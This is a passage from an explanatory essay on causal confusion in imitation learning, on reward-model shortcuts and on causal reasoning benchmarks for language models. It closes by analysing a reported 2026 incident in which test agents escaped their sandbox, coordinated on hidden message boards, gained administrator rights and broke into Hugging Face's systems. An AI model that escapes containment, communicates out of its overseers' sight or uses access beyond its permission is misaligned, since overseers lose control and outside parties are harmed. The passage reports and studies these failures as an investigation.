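| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Collisions varied a lot from run to run, but the distances support the same conclusion. Discarding all of the car's history is a crude fix because some of it is useful.

### Finding out which inputs the expert uses

If an observation has $n$ parts and the expert may use or ignore each one, there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. de Haan and colleagues train one network to cope with all of them. During training they hide a random subset of the inputs each time and tell the network which ones are missing. The recordings alone cannot show which subset is right, so the next step is an intervention, which can take two forms:

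- **Trial runs.** The network acts with different subsets hidden, and the method favors the inputs that go with a high total reward.
- **Questions to the expert.** The method collects the situations in which the subsets disagree most about what to do, and the expert gives the right action for each.

Both work because the network's mistakes put it in situations the expert never encountered, such as having a pedestrian close ahead while the brake light is off.

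On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the correct inputs. A rival method that also learns from trial runs needed about 1,500 on one of the tasks. Asking the expert questions also helped on the control tasks, and it took far fewer answers than the standard approach, in which the expert labels everything the network encounters. It was ineffective on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

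Trial runs require a way to score the result and a setting where failure is safe. The method also works best when each input represents one thing. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one control task so that each combined several things, the score after questioning the expert fell from −140 to −165.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both the scoring and the questions by choosing where each recording starts. At the start, no earlier braking could have turned on the light. If the experimenters set the starting position at random, anything the expert responds to should vary with that position, and so should the expert's next few actions. The method hides any input for which it finds no such link. Given enough recordings, and an expert who responds only to the real state of the system, it provably never hides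 an input the expert uses. In one simulated task, it did nearly as well as hiding the misleading input by hand, and in another it did somewhat less well.

Hiding inputs from a network can't supply a cause that nobody recorded. Pfrommer and colleagues mention a driver who hears other cars honking, while the network trained to imitate the driver has only video. No selection of video features would show why the driver reacted, so the engineers would have to add a microphone.

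### A robot that needed the clutter

Robots trained by imitation can fail after small changes to a scene. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, simulated a robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places on the table. A standard imitation method succeeded in 89% of attempts with those cubes present and 23% without them. Without them, the robot still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts but often failed to lift it or pass it on.

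They then tried several remedies, including a version of de Haan and colleagues' search through subsets of inputs:

| Training method | Success with no extra cubes |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23% |
| Features hidden at random, with no search afterwards | 48% |
| Features hidden at random, then a search for the best subset | 82% |
| Six extra cubes in varied places and colors | 34% |
| One to six extra cubes, equally often, in varied places and colors | 91% |

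Much of the improvement came from randomly hiding features during training, before any search for the right ones. Varying the number of cubes worked best, even though every training scene had at least one, but it required new demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues attribute the original failure to causal confusion. However, the six cubes never moved, so they could not have helped the network predict where the red cube was. A simpler explanation is that the robot may have failed just because the table looked unlike anything it had seen. Researchers call such a change in the inputs *covariate shift*, and some think it explains imitation failures in general better than causal confusion does. Showing that the cubes misled the network would require training it on data in which their positions were informative, then testing it on data in which they were not.

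### When the shortcut is the exact solution

More varied driving would eventually weaken the link between the brake light and the next action, but in some designs no amount of data can weaken a link like this. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a large robot model that stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. Let $b$ be the action the large model intended and $h$ the action the operator took. The small network learns to output the correction $\Delta = h - b$, and the robot carries out $b + \Delta$.

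It seems natural to give the small network $b$ as an input, since that is what it has to correct. But its error is

$$\Delta - (h - b) = (b + \Delta) - h,$$

which is also the error of a network that outputs $b + \Delta$ as its own prediction of the operator's action. Any solution to one problem gives an equally good solution to the other. Suppose the large model wants to move the gripper 5 millimeters and the operator moves it 3. The small network can get the right correction, −2, by working out the 3 from the camera images and subtracting the 5 it received as input. The robot then adds the 5 back, and the two cancel. The large model no longer contributes anything, and the small network has to do the whole task by itself, after training on a handful of takeovers.

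The correction is defined to include $b$, so this equivalence holds for any set of takeovers, however large. More takeovers might make the small network better at the whole task, but would not train it to build on the large model's skill.

Guo and colleagues' repair is to withhold $b$ and supply only its size. They tested this in a simulation in which a robot places a soft pad on a target:

| Version | Success rate |
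|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% |
| With corrections, $b$ supplied | 40.0% |
| With corrections, $b$ withheld | 95.0% |

The percentages are consistent with 40 attempts per version. With so few attempts, the gap between 95% and 40% is convincing, but the gap between 57.5% and 40% could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that supplying $b$ removes the benefit of the corrections, and weaker evidence that it makes the robot worse than before.

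The theorem does not guarantee that withholding $b$ will work. The large model computes $b$ from the same camera images, so a big enough correcting network could compute $b$ too and cancel it as before. The repair probably depends on the correcting network being too small to do this.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would use these predictions to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk. A neural network was the most accurate method, but the team judged it unsafe for patients and used logistic regression, a simpler method, instead (Caruana 2017, slides, in *Transparent ML*).

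Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals probably admitted most of these patients at once, some straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

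The missing variable is the care each patient received. These invented figures show how including it could reverse the pattern:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% die (90% of patients) | 25% die (10% of patients) | 7.0% die |
| No asthma | 4% die (10% of patients) | 10% die (90% of patients) | 9.4% die |

Patients with asthma do better than other patients overall but worse under either kind of care. A hospital that relied on the last column would send them home, where the relevant figure is closer to 25%.

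Recording the treatment would expose the problem but might not solve it. If every patient with asthma had gone to intensive care, the records would have no patients from whom to estimate the 25%. Doctors also send the sickest patients to intensive care, so a fair comparison would have to account for how ill each patient was on arrival. The doctors suggested that how soon patients seek help may also matter, because people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner.

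The model correctly predicted how many such patients die under usual treatment, which was the question its data could answer. Caruana (2022) thinks a model of this kind is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. He also lists other conditions that seemed to lower the risk, including a history of heart disease and of chest pain. Deleting only the asthma rule would have left those patterns in place, and all of them would have improved the model's score on held-back patients.

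### What preference data leave out

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The chatbot then trains to produce answers that score well. Most reward models assume that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. The comparisons record which answer won but usually not why. If better answers also tend to be longer, or to agree with the person judging them, a reward model can learn to reward length or agreement.

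Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how badly this can go even when the reward model looks excellent. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, then trained robots to maximize the learned scores:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
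|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the reward model gave the failing robot a higher score than the successful one. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the training data. In the feeding task, most recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned that moving further in that direction was always better, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not fix this error, because the spoon's position matters to the patient.

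A second version of the feeding task left out a cause by hiding the food from the reward model, and the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward also could not observe the food but succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn what the patient wanted but not to carry out the feeding.

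These experiments show that high accuracy on new comparisons is poor evidence that a reward model is safe to maximize. They do not measure how often human judgments mislead a reward model, because a computer program generated all the preferences from a known reward.

For chatbots, length is the most familiar suspect. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, makes answers both better and longer, while people care only about quality. The reward model observes length exactly but quality only through a noisy measurement. To see why it will reward length, let quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and let the noise have variance $s^2$. The best linear prediction of quality then gives the two inputs the weights

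$$w_{\text{measured quality}} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{length}} = \frac{\rho s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 1$, the weights are 0.43 on measured quality and 0.29 on length. A chatbot could therefore raise its score two thirds as much with one unit of padding as with one unit of measured quality. More data would make these weights more precise but would not move the weight on length towards zero, because length does help predict quality among the original answers. It stops helping only when a chatbot starts to lengthen its answers to raise its score.

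The paper's fix removes the part of the score that comes from length. This is right in the simulation because its designers made length irrelevant, but real readers may want a longer answer when the short one leaves something out.

### Correlated qualities and raters with different goals

The same difficulty arises between two qualities that people want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used a collection of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences from a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and varied the correlation between the two in the training set. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new examples fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples in which one quality tended to be high when the other was low, it fell from 64.5% to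 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation in the full collection is 0.63, so reward models ordinarily have to learn from data in which such qualities are correlated.

The people who judge the answers can also introduce confounding, because they often write the prompts. For example, medical experts ask about obscure topics and like technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor technical answers for everyone who asks about such topics. The rater's background affects both the question and the preference, and datasets seldom include that background.

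Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of failure with two kinds of prompt (ordinary requests for help and attempts to get harmful answers) and two goals for raters (helpfulness and harmlessness). When each goal occurred with only one kind of prompt in the training data, all three reward models they tried scored just under 55% on the opposite pairings. Adding some of those pairings to the training data helped all three. A network design that discouraged the model from inferring the goal from the prompt helped further. However, their models received each rater's goal as an input, and developers collecting ordinary feedback would not have that information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to raters at random and deliberately varying the features of the answers.

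### Testing for a shortcut

An engineer can test whether a reward model relies on formatting by changing only the formatting. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in each pair to remove its distinctive formatting, wordiness or tone. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 without its bullet points, the reward model's preference has flipped. The method records how much the score gap changes and how often the preference flips.

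A flip shows that the reward model depends on the formatting, but people may also find the plain version harder to read. Someone has to check that the rewriting left the content intact and that human raters still prefer the answer. *DynaCF* also assigns a sensitivity of zero to any pair it can't validly rewrite, so an engineer reading the scores could mistake an untested pair for a stable one.

Sorting existing answers by length is easier but less informative. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) compares average scores for mathematical answers of different lengths. The paper's own reward model gave nearly the same average score at every length, while the others clearly favored shorter answers. But longer answers may contain more mistakes, so a reward model that responded only to correctness could also give them lower average scores.

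Questions to the expert are most useful when they cover situations missing from the training data. For Tien and colleagues' reaching robot, this would mean showing people the spinning arm next to a successful reach and asking which they prefer. The original comparisons contained hardly any such pairs, because no arm spun that fast until a robot had trained on the learned reward.

A third test is to retrain on altered data and see whether the behavior changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that matters, such as accuracy. Because the rewriting may accidentally change other features, the method also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. This should teach the reward model to ignore their remaining differences, such as length or tone.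 If the flips stop after retraining on the altered data, but not after retraining on the same amount of unaltered data, the engineer has good evidence that the original data caused the shortcut.

### Selecting datasets with a property and imposing it

Suppose a team thinks its model handles dates badly because the training data contain few of them. Comparing models trained on existing datasets with few and many dates could mislead the team, because the datasets with few dates may also have shorter or simpler texts, and those differences could cause the failures. A cleaner comparison would build several datasets from each source of text, varying the number of dates.

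Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, measured how much this choice matters. Their texts came from *probabilistic finite automata*, simple machines that write strings of symbols by moving at random from state to state. Let $a$ be the machine, $D$ the dataset, $\mathcal{P}$ the property (for example, that a symbol occurs exactly 100 times) and $M$ the trained model's performance. Selecting datasets that happen to have the property gives

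$$P(M \mid D \in \mathcal{P}) = \sum_a P(M \mid D \in \mathcal{P}, a)\,P(a \mid D \in \mathcal{P}),$$

while imposing the property gives

$$P(M \mid do(D \in \mathcal{P})) = \sum_a P(M \mid D \in \mathcal{P}, a)\,P(a).$$

The second formula is the adjustment formula used for the search tool, with the machine in place of task difficulty. Selecting for the property gives too much weight to machines that often produce it, while imposing the property keeps the original mix of machines. Waiting for each machine to produce exactly the right count by chance would take far too long, so the researchers devised an algorithm that steers each machine to that count while otherwise preserving its probabilities.

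Researchers sampled 952 machines with 50 states each and, for 97 of them, set the number of times a symbol appeared in the data. When they set this count, the models' error on the symbol fell from the start as the count increased. In datasets where the count arose naturally, the error rose until the symbol appeared about 250 times, then fell. The machines that naturally produced few examples of a symbol were also easier to learn, which hid the benefit of extra examples and made it look as if a few more examples made a symbol harder to learn.

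The intervention does not completely isolate the count. A machine made to produce one symbol more often may also produce longer strings, and the result would include any effect of that length. In natural language, nobody can count occurrences of "reasoning about dates" as exactly as occurrences of a symbol.

### Influence scores and absent examples

When an engineer finds a shortcut, an obvious next question is which training examples caused it. *Influence functions* estimate how a model's behavior would change if one example counted for slightly more or less in training. If $L$ is the model's error on an example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, the effect of a little extra weight on training example $z$ on the error for a test example $t$ is approximately

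$$I(z,t) = -\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would increase the error on $t$. The method avoids having to remove each example in turn and retrain the model.

A small version of the driving problem shows what these scores can miss. A model computes a braking signal $w_1 p + w_2 \ell$, where $p$ is 1 if there is a pedestrian and $\ell$ is 1 if the brake light is on. In all 100 training examples $p$ and $\ell$ are equal, and the right signal is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. Training that starts from zero weights ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, which fits every example exactly but gives a signal of only 0.5 for a pedestrian when the light is off.

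Every influence score is now zero because the model makes no error on any training example, so $\nabla L(z)$ is zero for all of them. Removing any one example would change nothing. But adding one missing example, a pedestrian with the light off and the driver braking, would move the weights to $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ and fix the fault. The failure is caused by this gap in the data, which the influence ranking cannot show because it includes only examples already in the data.

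An engineer can put an invented example into the formula, but must first think of it and know the right action for it. In this case, $H$ also has no inverse, because the training data do not constrain the difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, but the size of the score then depends heavily on the constant the engineer chose. Even when $H$ has an inverse, the formula describes a small change near the present weights, while training on a whole category of missing examples might have produced very different weights.

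The most direct way to test whether a lack of certain examples caused a failure is to add them and train the model again from the start. For a large model, engineers usually train a finished copy a little further on the missing examples instead. This shows whether the examples can fix the failure now, which may differ from what the model would have learned if they had been in the original training data.

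## What text teaches a language model about causes

Language models learn mostly from text. Unlike driving recordings or preference data, text contains reports of experiments, explanations of mechanisms and people's beliefs about causes. When an engineer asks a language model why an agent failed, the model may therefore repeat a cause it has read about without inferring anything from the engineer's data. That cause can be correct, but the engineer needs to check it differently from a cause the model inferred from the data.

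### Causal facts in text

The sceptical case starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, which holds that observations alone cannot determine what interventions would do. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* applies this theorem to language models. It argues that because these models train on observational data, they are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", meaning association, and that any correct causal answer comes from regularities in the training text.

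But the theorem is about data from the system being studied, and text is often not that kind of data. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) compares a table of altitudes and temperatures with an encyclopedia article on how altitude affects temperature. An analyst needs extra assumptions to get the direction of causation from the table, while the article states it. The paper calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem, because text can contain the causal assumptions the theorem requires. The theorem by itself therefore doesn't show that a model trained on text lacks causal information.

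Zečević and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They conjecture that a model learns correlations between causal statements and recites them. This would explain why models answer some causal questions well and others badly, since text includes both true and false claims about causes. It would also mean that a model has little basis for an answer when no text describes the cause, which is a serious problem if the agent under investigation is a few weeks old.

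### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Text also contains records of experiments, and a model might learn from them how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a network trained only to imitate an expert. Each task had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. The expert changed each variable in turn, watched the others, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

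D had no effect on E in any training example, but in the tests E depended mainly on D or on a variable that acted through D. The network still came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simple correlation-based rules. In a version with ten variables, it also ran the right experiments on sets of variables that the expert had never tested together.

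A learner that never acted during training can therefore discover a cause that was missing from its training data. It needs demonstrations by someone who experiments and the ability to run its own experiments on the new system, since watching that system was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could learn experimental strategies from a few examples in its prompt when those examples included explanations. This is good evidence against the claim that such models can only recite, but it doesn't show that a model can find the cause of a new failure just by reading a log.

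### What an agent must know to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue from performance instead of training. They prove that any agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. "Copes well" means low *regret*, the shortfall in the agent's expected score compared with the best possible policy. The theorem has these conditions:

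- The agent's regret stays below a fixed bound under every local change to the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of such changes. A local change sets or transforms one variable without regard to the others. The agent may know which change has occurred, but it can't retrain.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Predicting an outage meets this condition, but repairing one does not.
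- Some change to the environment would alter the best decision.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, anyone who knows how the agent is scored can work out the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's decisions. Both cover every variable that affects the score, and both are exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent has a small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the graph may be missing weak arrows.

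An agent's decisions can reveal a causal effect. Suppose an agent predicts whether a website will fail, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. We tell it that with probability $q$ someone will shut down the database, and that otherwise someone will force the website to stay up. If a shutdown brings the website down with probability $r$, the website fails with probability $qr$. The best prediction changes from "stays up" to "fails" when $qr$ passes 1/2. If an optimal agent switches at $q = 0.625$, then $r$ must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

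The theorem doesn't establish that any particular language model has a causal model, because nobody can test a language model under every possible change. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal structure. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data is not enough to identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt to every change. They expect the result to extend to agents whose actions affect their environment, but they have not proved it.

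### When a model's own action looks like evidence

A model that learns from experts' actions can draw false conclusions when it acts itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, opens a box at random. In its training data the opened box always held the prize, so the model predicts with certainty that the box it opens will too, although the true probability is 1/2. They call this error *self-delusion*.

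The same thing could happen to an agent that repairs outages. Suppose the database and the network are at fault equally often, and engineers see an alert that usually shows which one is faulty. At each attempt, they restart the faulty part 90% of the time. Restarting the faulty part ends the outage 80% of the time, and restarting the other part coincides with recovery 20% of the time. The transcripts record the restarts and their results but not the alert.

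A model trained on these transcripts, acting without the alert, restarts the database by chance, and the outage continues. If the model treats its own restart as it would treat an engineer's, the probability that the database is at fault is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.09}{0.13} \approx 69\%.$$

The 0.9 and 0.1 are the mistake, because the model's choice had nothing to do with the alert. Treating the restart as an intervention removes them:

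| | Restart treated as evidence | Restart treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Database at fault, before the result | 90% | 50% |
| Database at fault, after the failed restart | 69% | 20% |
| Model restarts the database again | 65% | 26% |

More transcripts of the same kind would not help, because the engineers' restarts would still reveal what was in the alert. One remedy is to record the alert and show it to the model when it acts. Another is to let the model act during training while an engineer who can see the alert labels each step with the right action. The model learns to predict the engineer's choice, but the run continues from the model's own action. The model's restarts in these data carry no information about the fault, so it learns to ignore them. Ortega and colleagues show that a model generally cannot learn to do this from demonstrations alone without added assumptions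 about the hidden fact.

They also warn that adding a model's own text to its training data would reinforce its delusions. Yet *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on its own attempts to open a padlock reduced its delusions. This may be because the padlock data included the results of the attempts, which showed that the model's guesses did not reveal the code.

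Developers also train current chatbots in ways other than imitation, so it is unclear how large this effect is in them. The effect could help explain why models in the experiment described earlier corrected wrong claims less often when the claims appeared in their own reasoning, but other explanations are possible.

### Recalling a cause and inferring one

Some of language models' apparent skill at drawing causal graphs is memorization. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4-era models on graphs that researchers have used since the 1990s and on graphs published after the models' training ended. A language-model method scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, a famous small graph about lung disease, but 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because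 the five experts who built the new graph disagreed substantially about its arrows.

Language models remember some causal graphs better than others. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano to list the arrows of three well-known graphs. The model reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly. For a graph about property prices it gave 25 variables, only two of them correct, and for the third graph it gave nothing. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found that models answered questions about a causal relation more accurately when that relation appeared more often in their training text.

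A model can also propose a graph it has never seen by applying general knowledge to descriptions of the variables. *DMCD* (2026) tested whether a model's proposals came from memorized graphs and found no evidence that they did. The proposals depended on what the descriptions meant. Such a proposal can help an engineer with a new system if the system's parts work like the ones people have written about, but it is still not an inference from the system's data.

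### How current models do on causal tests

CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about causal graphs and probabilities. Early models did little better than guessing, while current reasoning models regularly score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. When they deleted the graph and background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A simple classifier trained on superficial features of the questions scored 87%. For many questions about a treatment's effect, for example, comparing two of the given probabilities is almost always enough to find the answer. Since a model can answer such questions without using the graph, the results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the test than of a weakness in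 the models.

On CounterBench, a newer test of counterfactuals, leading models scored 49% to 52%, about the same as guessing. But the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% there, so CounterBench seems to have shortcuts too. The low scores don't show why the models failed.

Corr2Cause, another older benchmark, tests whether a model can tell which causal relations follow from a list of correlations. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 and an external program for Bayesian inference together reached an F1 of 93.2. A much smaller model had scored 92.0 after training on 205,734 examples of the same task.

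Tests that make a model choose its own experiments are closer to failure analysis. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives models a budget for observations and experiments, and variables with random names so they cannot rely on recall. The models must find the direct causes of an outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all of them right in 14 of 15 cases when it received experiments that changed one candidate and held the others fixed. When the experiments let the other variables respond, and so measured total effects, it succeeded in only 9 of 15.

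Models did worse at producing such evidence. Across 3,802 runs in which all effects were linear, 94.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace arose before the model had made any comparison that could identify the effect. Raising the budget 125-fold improved one agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, but the agent still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of runs. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without prompting and found the exact set of causes every time in one comparison. Three models that had never run controlled experiments began running them after receiving a written five-step procedure, and their success rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%.

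Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, set a harder problem. A production system's output has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find a repair among about 25 controls. The descriptions sound realistic, but the benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowledge of the field is an unreliable guide. A model passes if its repair recovers at least 90% of the possible benefit and its account of the mechanism is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Counting only whether the repair worked, the results depended heavily on the structure of the fault:

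| Difficulty | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause that only one control can reach | 65% | 83% |
| Correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% |
| Two controls that work mainly together | 3% | 61% |
| Two independent causes | 2% | 6% |
| Treatment that helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra usually tested a relevant control, but in half of its investigations it never tried a repair that worked. It repaired 53% of the systems, while a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from three runs on only six systems of each kind. In a separate set of questions that stated which effect to measure, nine of 17 models scored at least 96%. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an engineer will get more reliable help by specifying the comparison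 than by asking for the cause.

Language models may also draw too many arrows in causal graphs. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a classical algorithm based on independence tests. The algorithm's F1 score was 42.7%, compared with 31.7% and 22.9% for the models and 23.6% for random graphs. The models added false arrows, whereas the algorithm's errors were omissions. Deb and colleagues present these results as a check on the benchmark, which they still plan to recalibrate.

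### Checking a cause that a model proposes

A proposal about a common piece of software may rest on manuals and thousands of incident reports. A proposal about how two agents influence each other in one company's system usually has no such support. These examples show what each kind needs:

| Proposal | Possible support in text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A full connection pool makes new database requests fail | Manuals and incident reports | Confirm that this version and configuration work as documented |
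| Retries filled the pool in this outage | The general mechanism, but not this event | Logs of the outage, or a replay with retries off |
| Longer summaries make this agent skip its final check | None about this agent | Reruns with the summary length set, compared with unchanged reruns |
| The choice of search tool makes no difference | Often only that nobody has mentioned an effect | Reruns with each tool |

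A documented mechanism shows what can cause a failure, and an investigator still needs evidence from the incident to show that it did.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that models should not supply arrows, even as starting assumptions for an algorithm. That seems too strict. Srivastava and colleagues gave a model's arrows to a classical algorithm as a starting point and got an F1 of 0.67 on the Alzheimer's graph, compared with 0.54 for the model's method alone. But their algorithm had to keep every link the model proposed, including false ones. An engineer can avoid this by treating each arrow as a hypothesis and noting what supports it.

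If a model's answer cites the data as evidence that one variable causes another, the engineer can replace the column names with random letters and repeat the question several times. If the causal claim disappears, it probably came from the names. It may still be right, but the data have not confirmed it. The engineer can also give the log to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the earlier diagnosis, to keep that diagnosis from biasing the new one.

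If the proposed repair works in reruns, the engineer should compare the remaining failure rate with the rate before the trouble began. If it is still higher, there is probably a second cause, which even the best models in *ACED* rarely repaired.

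## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a causal investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The incident is hard to explain because hundreds of agents influenced one another, several safeguards were off at once, and investigators could not rerun the main model.

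Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research, describes what the three investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

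### From a missing file to an intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to reach the internet. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages that had internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained for persistence and cooperation. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

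| Date (2026) | Agents | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | In training, one leaves a note in the package service asking for a missing file. Others find it, and a message board forms | |
| May 26 | Some reach the internet through the service | Around this time, one team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | During an ExploitGym run, some gain administrator rights over the service | Responders trace an alert to the test. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
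| July 4–7 | Heavy use crashes the service | Responders find the takeover, close the known hole, rebuild the service and restart the tests |
| July 8 | Some reach the internet again and build new message boards | |
| July 10–13 | They find leaked Hugging Face credentials, break into its servers and copy private data | |
| July 16–20 | Some take over an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face discloses a break-in on July 16. An alert on July 19 leads OpenAI to its own agents |

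The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know this.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

The table sorts the main suspected causes by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Suspected cause | Recorded sequence | Comparison or rerun | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
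| Training rewarded cheating | Cheating and probing rose during training | None | How much this changed behavior in July |
| Tasks had no safe exit | Agents that were stuck looked for other routes | Unsolved tasks against the rest | Whether a way to give up would have stopped them |
| Agents communicated | Credentials and methods passed between agents | None without a board | How far agents would have got alone |
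| Safeguards were off | Monitors did not run on these tests | Later tests with production safeguards | Whether the safeguards would have held in July |
| Staff missed warnings | Three warnings came before July 8 | None | What an earlier stop would have prevented |

The comparison between tasks is the strongest. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

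$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

The E-value for this ratio is about 93, so an unrecorded common cause is very unlikely to explain all of it. But the comparison gives a total effect, which includes any effect of having more time. An agent that solves its task submits and stops, so agents with unsolved tasks also had longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join it, which is consistent with time playing a part. A time limit and a way to report a broken task would be different repairs, and neither account compares them.

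The number of broken tasks may be higher than 198. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the intended flaw, but only 22% had never been solved. The percentages may differ because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, regardless of how the agent had obtained it.

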